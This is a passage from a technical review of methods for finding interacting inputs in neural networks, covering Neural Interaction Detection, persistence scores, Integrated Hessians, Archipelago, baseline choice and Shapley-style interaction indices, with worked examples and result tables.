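Training doesn't usually seem to produce such networks. Tsang (2020), in *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, trained a network on x1x2 + x3x4 and found that it tended to keep the two interactions apart in the first hidden layer and mix them in the second. This supports reading only the first layer, where fewer false combinations appear. (A later design, Neural Interaction Transparency, keeps interactions apart in all layers.)

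### The test on ten known functions

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten made-up functions of ten inputs, with 30,000 records for each. The networks had hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units. Each method's score is its AUC, here the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen interacting pair above a randomly chosen non-interacting pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows five of the functions and the average over all ten.

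| Function | Two-way ANOVA | H-statistic | Additive Groves | NID | NID with single-input networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F4 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| F5 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F6 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| F7 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Average of all ten | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

NID had the highest average and ran orders of magnitude faster than Additive Groves. But each method used its own kind of model (the H-statistic, for example, came from an ensemble of rules), so the results compare whole procedures. They don't show that weights are more informative about a given network than partial dependence is.

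The single-input networks helped on F2 and F4, which contain main effects that a plain network mixes with other inputs, but they hurt on F6. One term of F6 is √(x8² + x9² + x10²), the distance r of a point from the origin. This is a third-order interaction, but the additive function (1 + x8² + x9² + x10²)/2 approximates it closely. The difference is exactly (1 − r)²/2, which is below 0.125 for more than 90% of the records. Other terms of F6 vary by as much as 17, so training gains little from representing the interaction. When Tsang and colleagues plotted the three single-input networks, they found the expected parabolas. These networks had modeled the interaction as main effects, and NID gave its three pairs low scores.

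Tsang and colleagues also tried 1,000 inputs with 950 interacting pairs and reached an AUC of 0.984 from 10,000 records. Even with an AUC this high, many pairs that don't interact can still rank near the top of the list. There are about 498,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.984 means that an interacting pair is outranked, on average, by 1.6% of them, or about 8,000.

### Merged and missing sets

Larger sets of interacting variables are harder to identify correctly. The function x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 contains only pairwise interactions, and NID often ranks the interactions in such functions perfectly when it scores only pairs. The greedy ranking, however, often reports a single triple. Units A, B and C above show how this can happen, since each gives its highest score to a different pair but all three add to the triple's score. Tsang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the algorithm merges separate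 pairs or the network approximates them with a third-order interaction.

The extreme case is a dataset of 16 measurements of printed letters, where the task is to tell A–M from N–Z. NID reported one interaction among all 16 inputs. That may be correct, since the split of the alphabet has nothing to do with the letters' shapes. But the additive model then contains a network that receives every input, which is an ordinary neural network. The model predicts well enough to pass the cut-off but doesn't show how the measurements combine.

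NID also misses many sets of interacting inputs. In a test with 200 inputs, where the interactions were products of two to five inputs, it found between 19% and 30% of the products of each size. A competing method called Shooter found at least 96%, though it assumes that every interaction is a product, which was true in this test. Correlated inputs also cause NID to report false interactions and miss real ones.

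In *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020) repeated the test on the ten functions with a method that uses mixed derivatives of a smooth network. Its average AUC for pairs was 0.975, and it reached 0.95 on F6 without single-input networks. For third-order interactions, it scored 0.76 and NID scored 0.08. Lerman and colleagues counted only interactions that at least one of the two methods had proposed, so these scores don't measure how many of the true triples either method found. They attribute NID's low score to its tendency to find large sets and miss the smaller ones inside them. At order five the gap was small, 0.97 against 0.92.

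### Persistence: how clearly a set stands apart

A NID score depends on the weakest input in a set and ignores how strong the inputs outside it are. In 2020, Liu, Song and colleagues, in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, proposed a score that takes both into account. They borrowed the idea from persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that looks for features of a shape that remain visible over a wide range of scales. Their method, persistence interaction detection, works as follows:

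1. Divide all weights by the largest absolute weight in the network.
2. Remove every connection, then put them back one at a time, from the largest absolute weight to the smallest.
3. At each first-layer unit, note the weight at which all the inputs in a set, and no others, first have a path through the unit to the output. This is the set's birth.
4. Note the weight at which another input joins them. This is the set's death.
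5. Score the set by the gap between the two weights, and combine the gaps over all units.

Suppose that x1, x2 and x3 enter a unit with weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and that the unit connects to the output with a weight of 0.8. The set of x1 and x2 is born at 0.7, when x2 joins x1, and dies at 0.2, when x3 joins them, so its gap is 0.5. If the weight of x3 were 0.69, the gap would be only 0.01. The NID strength of the pair would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 in both cases.

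Liu and colleagues proved that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the scores, so a little extra training shouldn't reorder the list much. The proof doesn't help when a network is retrained from different starting weights, because the weights then change a lot. Like NID, the method ignores biases, so it gives the AND network and the adding network the same score.

On the ten functions, persistence had an average AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.951 for NID on the same trained networks. Persistence scored higher on seven functions, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. NID had averaged 0.92 in its original test, which used the same functions and numbers of hidden units. Training the networks differently therefore changed the average AUC about five times as much as replacing the scoring rule. Liu and colleagues found that both methods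 are sensitive to the strength of the penalty on weights.

To test whether the detected interactions are useful, they also combined the inputs in each of the top ten sets into a new input and gave the new inputs to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. On data about Amazon employees' access to computer systems, the forest's AUC rose from 0.838 to 0.846 with sets from persistence and fell to 0.832 with sets from NID. On data from particle physics, neither method made a noticeable difference.

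### An independent comparison on immune receptors

A method's inventors usually choose its tests, but *Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data* (Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues, 2025) is by an outside group. It compares NID with six methods that don't use neural networks. Two use the lasso, one uses a random forest, and three use logic regression, which builds AND and OR rules from yes-or-no inputs.

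The data were simulated antibody sequences, each a chain of 15 amino acids, and the task was to predict whether an antibody binds to its target. Each input recorded whether a particular amino acid occurred at a particular position. Minotto and colleagues removed the rare inputs, leaving about 215, which form 23,005 pairs and 1.6 million triples. They then planted a motif of two or more amino acids in a fixed share of the sequences. The log-odds of binding depended on five main effects, each of size 1, and on an interaction that applied only when the whole motif was present. They created 100 data sets for each setting and counted how often each method ranked the planted interaction first.

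When a motif of two amino acids occurred in 20% of the sequences, most methods succeeded in more than 80 of the 100 data sets, even with only 1,000 sequences in each. This setting was favourable because the interaction had a strength of 8, more than the five main effects together. Minotto and colleagues also report results for one of the lasso methods with weaker interactions, again with 1,000 sequences.

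| Strength of the interaction | Data sets in which the pair ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 78 |
| 8 | 91 |

The other methods followed a similar pattern. An interaction as strong as one main effect therefore usually escaped detection.

Motifs of three amino acids were much harder to find, even at full strength. With 1,000 sequences, only one of the logic regression methods detected them reliably. All the methods did better with 10,000 sequences, but NID still ranked the triple first less often than the methods that use trees or logic rules. It usually found one of the pairs inside the triple instead.

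This is the opposite of the mistake with x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3, where NID reported a triple instead of pairs. NID's use of the minimum weight can explain both. The unit ReLU(1.1·x1 + x2 + 0.9·x3 − 2.1) computes a pure three-way AND, since it outputs 0.9 when all three inputs are 1 and zero otherwise. If its aggregated weight is 1, the pair x1 and x2 gets a strength of 1 and the triple gets 0.9. The pair ranks first when one unit computes the whole interaction, but the triple can rank first when several units share it and rank the inputs differently, so the order can depend on how training happened to divide the computation.

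NID's main advantage was speed, as it was by far the fastest method at every size. The best method for triples took about 60 hours with 10,000 sequences and more than 500 hours with 100,000. Only NID and one lasso method processed 100,000 sequences in under 100 hours, and that lasso method finds only pairs. Minotto and colleagues ran NID without the single-input networks, so we can't tell from the comparison whether these would have helped.

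### Main effects that hide an interaction

The methods did best when the motif occurred in 10% or 20% of the sequences and worse when it occurred in half of them, even though a more common motif should be easier to detect because it provides more examples. They also did slightly better when the amino acids in the motif had no main effects.

To find out why, Minotto and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on the true main effects, once with the true interaction and once without it. The table shows how much including the interaction raised the AUC for predicting binding after training on 5,000 sequences.

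| Share of sequences with the motif | Neither amino acid has a main effect | At least one has | Both have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.029 | 0.0034 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.030 | 0.0070 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.030 | 0.012 |

If both amino acids have main effects and half of the sequences contain the motif, including the interaction raises the AUC by less than 0.001, even though the interaction is eight times as strong as a main effect. This happens because planting the motif makes its amino acids occur together. Suppose that each would otherwise appear at its position in 10% of sequences, independently of the other. When half of the sequences contain the motif, 92% of the sequences with one of the amino acids also have the other. Either one is then almost as informative as the pair, so the main effects can predict almost as well without the interaction. This is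 a milder form of the problem with two inputs that are always equal. When only 5% of sequences contain the motif, the figure falls from 92% to 41%, and including the interaction raises the AUC more.

The large gains for amino acids without main effects need more caution, because the regression without the interaction leaves both amino acids out. Most of the 0.43 therefore probably comes from including them at all, rather than from their interaction. A detection method has access to all 215 inputs in every setting and can always use the two amino acids separately, which may be why the actual difference in detection was slight.

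Minotto and colleagues then applied the methods to 45,361 real antibody sequences, of which 14,517 bind to a protein called HER2. Fourteen pairs appeared in the top ten of more than one method, and several of them included the amino acid glycine at position 8. A logistic regression with only main effects had an AUC of 0.88 on sequences held back for testing. Adding the detected interactions raised it to 0.89, while a neural network in an earlier study had reached 0.91. The small gain doesn't prove that the interactions are weak, because main effects may have absorbed them here too. Nobody knows the true interactions in these data, so the main evidence for the fourteen pairs is the agreement between methods, which is weakened by the fact that all the methods used the same sequences.

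## Interactions in a single prediction, by second derivatives and double differences, 2018 to 2024

NID gives one list of interactions for a whole network. This suits data such as the antibody sequences, where each input always records the same thing, but not text, where the third word may be "not" in one film review and "actor" in the next. From about 2018, researchers working on language therefore asked which inputs a network had combined in a single prediction.

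Negation was a standard example. Suppose a network scores the sentiment of a text, with positive numbers for praise. It gives 0 to a blank text, 2 to "good", −0.5 to "not" and −1.5 to "not good". The double difference is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3. If a method allows only one score per word, the −3 has to be added to the score of "not" or "good", or split between them, and "good" can end up with a negative score.

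### Contextual decomposition

In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) compared methods for scoring words and phrases in reviews of businesses. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", four existing methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Their method, contextual decomposition, scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

The method is for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text word by word and keep a running memory. At each word, the network multiplies the old memory and the new information by "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that themselves depend on the words. These products let one word change the effect of another. Contextual decomposition scores a phrase as follows:

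1. Write each factor as a sum of a part that comes from the phrase and a part that comes from the rest of the text.
2. Multiply out the products. If a and c come from the phrase and b and d from the rest, (a + b)(c + d) gives ac, ad, bc and bd.
3. Credit ac to the phrase and the other three terms to the rest.
4. Carry both totals forward to the next word. After the last word, the phrase's total gives its contribution to the logit.

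We count the products of "not" and "good" in the score for "not good", but assign them to the rest of the input when scoring "good" alone. Subtracting the two single-word scores from the phrase's score therefore shows the interaction. Murdoch and colleagues report that their method recovered both positive and negative negations from a network trained on film reviews.

The first step is only approximate. The network passes sums through S-shaped functions, so the method must divide an output such as tanh(y1 + y2) between y1 and y2. It does this by averaging over the orders in which they can be added. If both are 1, the first gets tanh(1) = 0.76 and the second gets tanh(2) − tanh(1) = 0.20, so each receives 0.48 on average. But y1 and y2 also interact through tanh, by 0.96 − 0.76 − 0.76 = −0.56, and the averaging includes half of this interaction in each score instead of showing it separately.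 *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies this way of dividing the output as a source of error. The method also needs separate rules for each kind of network.

### Second derivatives and the ReLU problem

Second derivatives can measure interactions in any smooth network. PaD2 had already used them in 2006 to rank pairs of inputs over a whole dataset, but they can also describe interactions in a single record. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives at a point.

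If two inputs don't interact, the output's slope along one doesn't depend on the other, so their mixed second derivative is zero. Conversely, if the mixed derivative is zero throughout a small box around a record, every double difference inside the box is zero, so the two inputs don't interact there. A zero at a single point doesn't rule out an interaction around it. For example, the mixed derivative of x1²·x2² is 4·x1·x2, which is zero at (0,0), but the inputs interact in every box around that point.

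This reasoning fails for ReLU networks, as it did for PaD2. In the AND network, the slope along x1 jumps from 0 to 1 on the line x1 + x2 = 1, and the second derivative is zero everywhere off that line. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues point out in *SmoothHess* (2023) that averaging the Hessian over random points near the record doesn't help, because the average of zeros is zero.

A common remedy replaces each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of similar shape:

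SoftPlus(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)).

A larger β makes the bend sharper. The next table shows what the replacement does to the AND network.

| β | Second derivative at (1,1) | Second derivative at (1,0) | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 25 | 0.99 |
| ReLU | 0 | undefined | 1 |

With β = 1, the second derivatives are moderate, but the smoothed network keeps only a quarter of the interaction. With β = 100, the smoothed network nearly matches the original, but its second derivative is very large at the bend and negligible elsewhere. Someone who calculated it at (1,1), the only record where the output is 1, would conclude that the inputs hardly interact.

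### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoided this by adding up second derivatives along a path instead of taking them at one point. They started from integrated gradients, an existing method that scores single inputs. It needs a baseline x′, a set of reference values that stand for the inputs being absent, such as a blank text. The score of input i is

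φi(x) = (xi − xi′) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi dt,

where the slope is taken at x′ + t(x − x′) and t runs from 0 to 1. The scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Each score is itself a function of all the inputs, so Janizek and colleagues applied the method to it a second time, to find how much input j contributes to the score of input i. For two different inputs, the result is

Γij(x) = (xi − xi′)(xj − xj′) · ∫∫ st · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj ds dt,

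with the second derivative taken at x′ + st(x − x′) and both s and t running from 0 to 1. The entry for an input with itself, Γii, has the same form plus a term with the first derivative, (xi − xi′) · ∫∫ ∂f/∂xi ds dt. All the entries together again add up to f(x) − f(x′).

For f = x1·x2 with a baseline of 0, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere and the integral of st is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so Γ12 and Γ21 are both x1x2/4. For Γ11, the second derivative of f with respect to x1 alone is zero, so only the slope term contributes. The slope along x1 at the point st·x is st·x2, which again gives x1x2/4. Γ22 is the same by symmetry, so all four entries are x1x2/4.

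Janizek and colleagues interpret Γ11 and Γ22 as main effects. This interpretation attributes half the output of a pure product, x1x2, to the inputs individually, although neither input changes the output while the other is at its baseline of 0. The double difference from the baseline attributes all of x1x2 to the pair.

The split also depends on how the function behaves between the input values that occur in the data. For inputs of 0 or 1, the AND network has the same outputs as x1·x2. But as its SoftPlus curves approach ReLU, the two entries for the pair add up to only 0.35 at (1,1), against 0.5 for the product. No record lies on the path between (0,0) and (1,1), so such data cannot show which split is better.

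Integrated Hessians can still show effects that scores for single inputs miss. Janizek and colleagues use XOR as an example, written as x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. This function outputs 0 at both (0,0) and (1,1), and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives both inputs a score of 0 at each point. At (1,1), Integrated Hessians splits each input's score into a main effect of 0.5 and an interaction of −0.5.

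They also compared two language networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, which was pretrained on a large body of text, classified it as positive with 98% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A simpler network classified it as negative with 98% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

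### How well Integrated Hessians recovered known interactions

Janizek and colleagues also used artificial data, because a convincing example doesn't show that the numbers are right. They drew five independent inputs and built one target from all ten pairwise products, with coefficients from 10 down to 1 in size. A second target used the larger or smaller value of each pair instead of the product. They trained a smooth network with two hidden layers on each target until it explained more than 99% of the variance. The table gives the rank correlation between the true and detected interactions, where 1 means the correct order. The Shapley interaction index, from game theory, averages double differences over many contexts.

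| Method | Products, whole dataset | Products, single records | Larger/smaller value, whole dataset | Larger/smaller value, single records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Hessian at the record | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| NID | 0.86 | – | 0.88 | – |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.79 | 0.00 | −0.29 | 0.00 |

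The plain Hessian ranked the pairs perfectly over the whole dataset but failed on single records. This is probably because the second derivative of 10·x1·x2 is 10 for every record, while the product's contribution changes size and sign from one record to the next. Integrated Hessians multiplies by the inputs, so its scores change with the contribution.

The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Hessians gives each product exactly a quarter of its true contribution. It therefore always ranks the products correctly if the network has learned the function. The second target is a fairer test, and the correlation for single records on that target was 0.31.

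The clearest advantage of Integrated Hessians was speed. With 500 inputs, computing the Shapley index for 1,000 records would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours, even with sampling. But Integrated Hessians measures interactions only between pairs of inputs.

### Finding the bend from first derivatives

Torop and colleagues later smoothed the network's output rather than every hidden unit. They shift the record by small random amounts, calculate the slopes at each shifted point, and check whether the slope along one input tends to be larger when another input is shifted upward. For example, the AND network has a bend at (1,0). Raising x1 from there tends to move the point to where the slope along x2 is 1, and lowering x1 tends to move it to where that slope is 0. This correlation indicates the interaction, and calculating it requires only first derivatives, which a ReLU network has almost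 everywhere.

Torop and colleagues proved that this gives the Hessian of the smoothed output. They tested it by using the estimated first and second derivatives to predict how image classifiers respond to small changes in an image. Their errors were lower than with SoftPlus in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and size of change, even though they had tried over 100 values of β for SoftPlus and only three settings for their own method. Their error was about half as large for the class scores of small colour photographs, and about a fifth smaller for handwritten digits.

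The analyst still has to choose how large the shifts are. At (1,1), short shifts never cross the bend of the AND network, so the estimate is close to zero. The Hessian's size is also a problem, since a typical photograph in the ImageNet collection has about ten billion pairs of inputs.

*Second Glance* (Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan, 2024) proposed training a second network to predict the first network's slopes from its inputs. The second network's own slopes then estimate the missing second derivatives. On two standard datasets with five inputs each, one about bank customers and one about incomes, the second networks explained 91% and 83% of the variation in the first networks' slopes.

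A good fit to the slopes doesn't guarantee good second derivatives, though. The slope of the AND network jumps from 0 to 1. A second network might rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1 or 0.01 and fit nearly all the records equally well, but its own slope there would be about 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

Shahid and colleagues compared the signs of their interactions with those from another method applied to boosted decision trees. The signs agreed in 45.4% of cases for the bank data and 50.4% for the incomes. Random signs would agree half the time on average, so the comparison doesn't support the method, although Shahid and colleagues regard it as validation because they calculate that random signs would match half the time with a probability of only about 0.01%. The comparison doesn't refute the method either, since the trees may have learned different interactions from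 the networks.

### Grouping second derivatives to reduce noise

Scientists often want to know which inputs interact in general, and they can find out by combining the second derivatives for many records. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2020) compares three ways to do this. The following made-up numbers show how the three differ for four records in two groups.

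| | Pair that interacts | Pair that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Second derivatives in group 1 | 2.1, 1.9 | 0.1, −0.1 |
| Second derivatives in group 2 | −1.9, −2.1 | −0.1, 0.1 |
| Absolute value of the overall average | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the absolute values | 2 | 0.1 |
| Average within each group, then average of the absolute values | 2 | 0 |

Averaging before taking absolute values cancels the noise, but it also cancels the interaction, because the interaction changes sign between the groups. Taking absolute values first keeps both. Averaging within groups of similar records cancels the noise and keeps the interaction, provided that the interaction has the same sign within each group. Using more groups captures more complicated interactions but leaves more noise. Cui and colleagues form the groups with a standard clustering algorithm and add groups until the ranking of the pairs stabilizes.

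A Bayesian neural network also makes it possible to estimate how certain each interaction is, because training produces a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set. The method draws many sets of weights from this distribution, calculates the grouped measure for each, and counts an interaction as significant if the 95% interval of the results excludes zero.

The false-positive rate was estimated by shuffling the targets 500 times in each of three datasets, so that any interaction found was false.

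| Dataset | Average first | Grouped | Absolute values first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Bicycle rentals | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21% |
| Energy use of buildings | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

The grouped measure came close to the intended 5% on two datasets and reached about 10% on the third. Shuffling also destroys the main effects, as in Olden and Jackson's test, so the rates could be higher in real data, where a network may model main effects as interactions.

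On the unshuffled house prices, the number of rooms and the population had the largest interaction, 1.53, with an interval from 0.03 to 3.03. Longitude and latitude had the second largest, 0.90, with a narrower interval from 0.24 to 1.56. Cui and colleagues therefore had better evidence for the interaction between longitude and latitude, because the lower end of its interval was farther from zero. NID also ranked this pair first in its test on Californian house prices.

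Janizek and colleagues object that any measure based on the Hessian at the records can miss interactions if the network's output is flat there. For example, when a network has learned XOR, its output may be flat around all four input combinations and change only between them. Every second derivative in the average is then close to zero, so grouping can't recover the interaction.

### Archipelago

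Double differences avoid the whole problem of derivatives, but a pair can have a different one in each context, meaning each setting of the other inputs. Archipelago, which Tsang and colleagues published in 2020, uses only two contexts. For a sentence, it works as follows:

1. Keep the other words as they are in the sentence, calculate the pair's double difference, and square it.
2. Replace all the other words with blanks, and do the same.
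3. Average the two squares, and rank the pairs by the result.
4. Merge the top pairs that share a word into larger sets.
5. Score each set by the output when only that set is present, minus the output for a blank text.

Many of the runs serve several pairs, so ten words take 112 runs of the network instead of 1,024 for all combinations.

Archipelago uses one number to find interactions and another to describe them. Suppose a network gives −2 to "bad", −2 to "awful", −3 to both together and 0 to neither. The double difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 1, which is positive because the second word lowers the score by less than the first. Tsang and colleagues consider a positive score for "bad awful" misleading, so Archipelago reports −3. This is easier to read, but it includes the main effects of both words, so it doesn't measure their interaction.

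This affects how to interpret their main experiment. They trained the language network BERT to judge film reviews and compared its phrase scores with people's ratings of the same phrases on a five-point scale. For each method, they used the highest and lowest tenth of the scores.

| Method | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.84 |
| Contextual decomposition, later variant | 0.74 |
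| Integrated gradients | 0.74 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.13 |

People rated whole phrases, and most of the sentiment of "very bad" comes from "bad". A method that leaves out main effects should do poorly on this test even if it measures interactions perfectly. Integrated gradients, which scores only single words, reached 0.74. The experiment therefore supports Archipelago as a way to score phrases but gives little evidence about which method measures interactions best.

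Merging overlapping pairs causes errors similar to NID's. If a network computes x1x2 + x2x3, Archipelago merges the two pairs into one set of three inputs because they share x2, even though the network has no third-order interaction.

Measuring in only these two contexts can also miss an interaction. Suppose the output is 1 only when three words are present and three others are absent. If the sentence contains all six, every pair has a double difference of zero in both contexts. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures of present and absent inputs are unlikely. They argue that a blank has no meaning for the network to combine with a word.

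Later work such as *H-Sets* (2026), which uses Hessians to find sets of interacting inputs in image classifiers, still includes Archipelago among the methods for comparison.

### The choice of baseline

Archipelago and Integrated Hessians both measure an interaction relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change even the interaction's sign, as it can for f = x1·x2 at the record (2,2).

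| Baseline | Double difference | Γ12 in Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 4 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (2,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (3,1) | −1 | −0.25 |

Every row uses the same network and record. With a baseline of (2,0), the first input already has its baseline value, so neither method can assign it any interaction. The same is true of black pixels when the baseline is a black image, so both methods will ignore the darkest parts of a dark object even if an image classifier depends on that object.

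Text has no obvious baseline either. Tsang and colleagues replaced words with an underscore, and Janizek and colleagues used the numbers a language network receives for padding. Murdoch and colleagues, who ran integrated gradients for comparison, chose a row of full stops after long experiments and correspondence with the method's inventors.

One reply is to average over many baselines. Janizek and colleagues draw them from the training data, which replaces an artificial blank with values that really occur. For a double difference with two independent inputs, the average is

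f(x1, x2) − (average over x2) − (average over x1) + (average over both).

This is the interaction term f12 of functional ANOVA. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution, so the result again depends on how common each input value is. Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no method for scoring single inputs is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report the baseline along with the scores.

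Signed double differences can cancel when they are averaged over the values of the other inputs, as they do in three-input parity. Archipelago squares them before averaging, so another context can add evidence of an interaction but cannot cancel it. Tsang and colleagues tested whether two contexts were enough by adding random ones and measuring how much each addition changed the list of top pairs. Adding the blank text as a second context, after the sentence itself, changed the list a great deal, while adding a third changed it much less. They took this as support for stopping at two. But each new context makes up a smaller share of the average, so the list would tend to settle even if each one contained different interactions.

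## Dividing one prediction among sets of inputs, 1999 to 2026

Archipelago measures the interaction between a pair of words in only two contexts, although a ten-word sentence has 256. Decades earlier, game theorists had worked out how to average over all such contexts because they wanted to divide the profit of a joint venture among its members. Machine learning researchers now use the same rules to divide a network's output among its inputs.

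In this approach, the inputs are the players of a cooperative game. The payoff v(S) for any set S of inputs is the network's output when only the inputs in S are left unmasked, minus its output when every input is masked, so the payoff is zero when S is empty. Like double differences, payoffs depend on the baseline or, if masking averages over real records, on whether the average accounts for the correlations between inputs, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

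### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the payoff that all the players earn together:

1. Put the inputs in a random order.
2. Start with every input masked, and unmask them one at a time in that order.
3. Credit each input with the change in the output when its turn comes.
4. Average the credits over all possible orders.

The sentiment network in the previous section gives 2 to "good", −0.5 to "not" and −1.5 to "not good". Two words can be ordered in only two ways.

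| Order | Credit for "not" | Credit for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −0.5 | −1 |
| "good" first | −3.5 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −2 | 0.5 |

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties, or axioms. The scores add up to the full payoff (efficiency). Interchangeable inputs get the same score (symmetry). An input that never changes the payoff gets zero (dummy). If a game is the sum of two others, each input's score is the sum of its scores in those two games (linearity). Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on this rule in 2017, and SHAP became one of the most widely used methods for scoring inputs.

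The Shapley values of "not" and "good" include the interaction between the words but don't show it separately. Each word gets half of the double difference of −3, so "good" scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and "not" scores −0.5 − 1.5 = −2. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that "good" has a slightly positive effect on the network's output and "not" a very negative one, regardless of the other word.

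### The Harsanyi dividend

The economist John Harsanyi described a finer division, which gives every set of inputs its own share. The dividend of a set is its payoff minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. Written out in terms of payoffs, it is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L), with one term for each subset L of S,

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. The dividend of a single input is its effect when everything else is masked. The dividend of a pair is its double difference in that same context. For "not good", the dividends are 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −3 for the pair, and they add up to −1.5.

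In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) write an input's Shapley value as the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain it, each divided by the number of inputs in the set. With all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, for example, x1x2x3 and (x1 + x2 + x3)/3 both give each input a Shapley value of 1/3, although the first function consists entirely of a three-way interaction and the second has no interactions. An input can also have a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several interactions, if their contributions cancel.

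The dividends are the terms of functional ANOVA evaluated at one record, if masking averages over records whose inputs are independent. The previous section showed this for a pair of inputs.

Ten inputs have 1,023 dividends, too many to read. A common compromise is to report only single inputs and pairs, which leaves 55 scores. The main interaction indices differ in how they assign the remaining 968 dividends to those scores.

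### One product, five answers

The function x1x2x3, again with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, has a payoff of 1 when all three inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The triple therefore has a dividend of 1 and every single input and pair has a dividend of 0, so a list of dividends that stops at pairs would contain only zeros.

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published the Shapley interaction index in 1999. For a pair, it is a weighted average of the double difference over all contexts. To draw a context, treat the pair as one player, put the players in random order, and unmask the inputs that come before the pair. For n inputs, a context T has the weight

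|T|! · (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

The double difference of x1 and x2 is 1 if x3 is present and 0 if it is masked. Input x3 comes before the pair in half of the orders, so the pair's index is 1/2. For a single input, the index is the ordinary Shapley value, here 1/3. The indices of the three pairs and three single inputs add up to 2.5, although the output to be divided is only 1.

Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values correct this total. At order two, they keep the pair scores and subtract half of each from both of its inputs. Each input belongs to two pairs, so its score becomes 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6, and the total is 1. (Later papers often call these values k-SII.)

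Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) proposed another division in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. At order two, their index gives each single input its dividend. For a pair, it averages the double difference over all orders of the inputs, where the only other inputs present are those that come before both members of the pair. Input x3 comes before both x1 and x2 in a third of the orders, so each pair gets 1/3 and each single input gets 0. The name refers to the Taylor series, which describes a function by its derivatives at a starting point and a remainder that collects everything else. The pair values correspond to that remainder.

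Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) introduced in *Faith-Shap*, treats the problem as a regression. It looks for scores that predict the payoff of every set S as well as possible when we add up the scores of all inputs and pairs inside S. The prediction must be exact when every input is present and when none is. The other sets have weights proportional to

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

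where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Suppose each input in the example gets a score s and each pair a score p. The exact prediction for the full set requires 3s + 3p = 1, so p = 1/3 − s. The prediction is s for a single input and 2s + p = s + 1/3 for two inputs, while the true payoff is 0 in both cases. All six sets have the same weight, so the best s minimizes s² + (s + 1/3)². The solution is s = −1/6 and p = 1/2.

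| Scores up to order two | Each input | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree here, but not in general. For a product of four inputs, n-Shapley values give 1/3 to each pair and −1/4 to each input, while Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5.

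### What each index gives up

All five rules satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Once pairs of inputs also receive scores, these axioms and efficiency no longer determine a single rule, so each index needs a further requirement.

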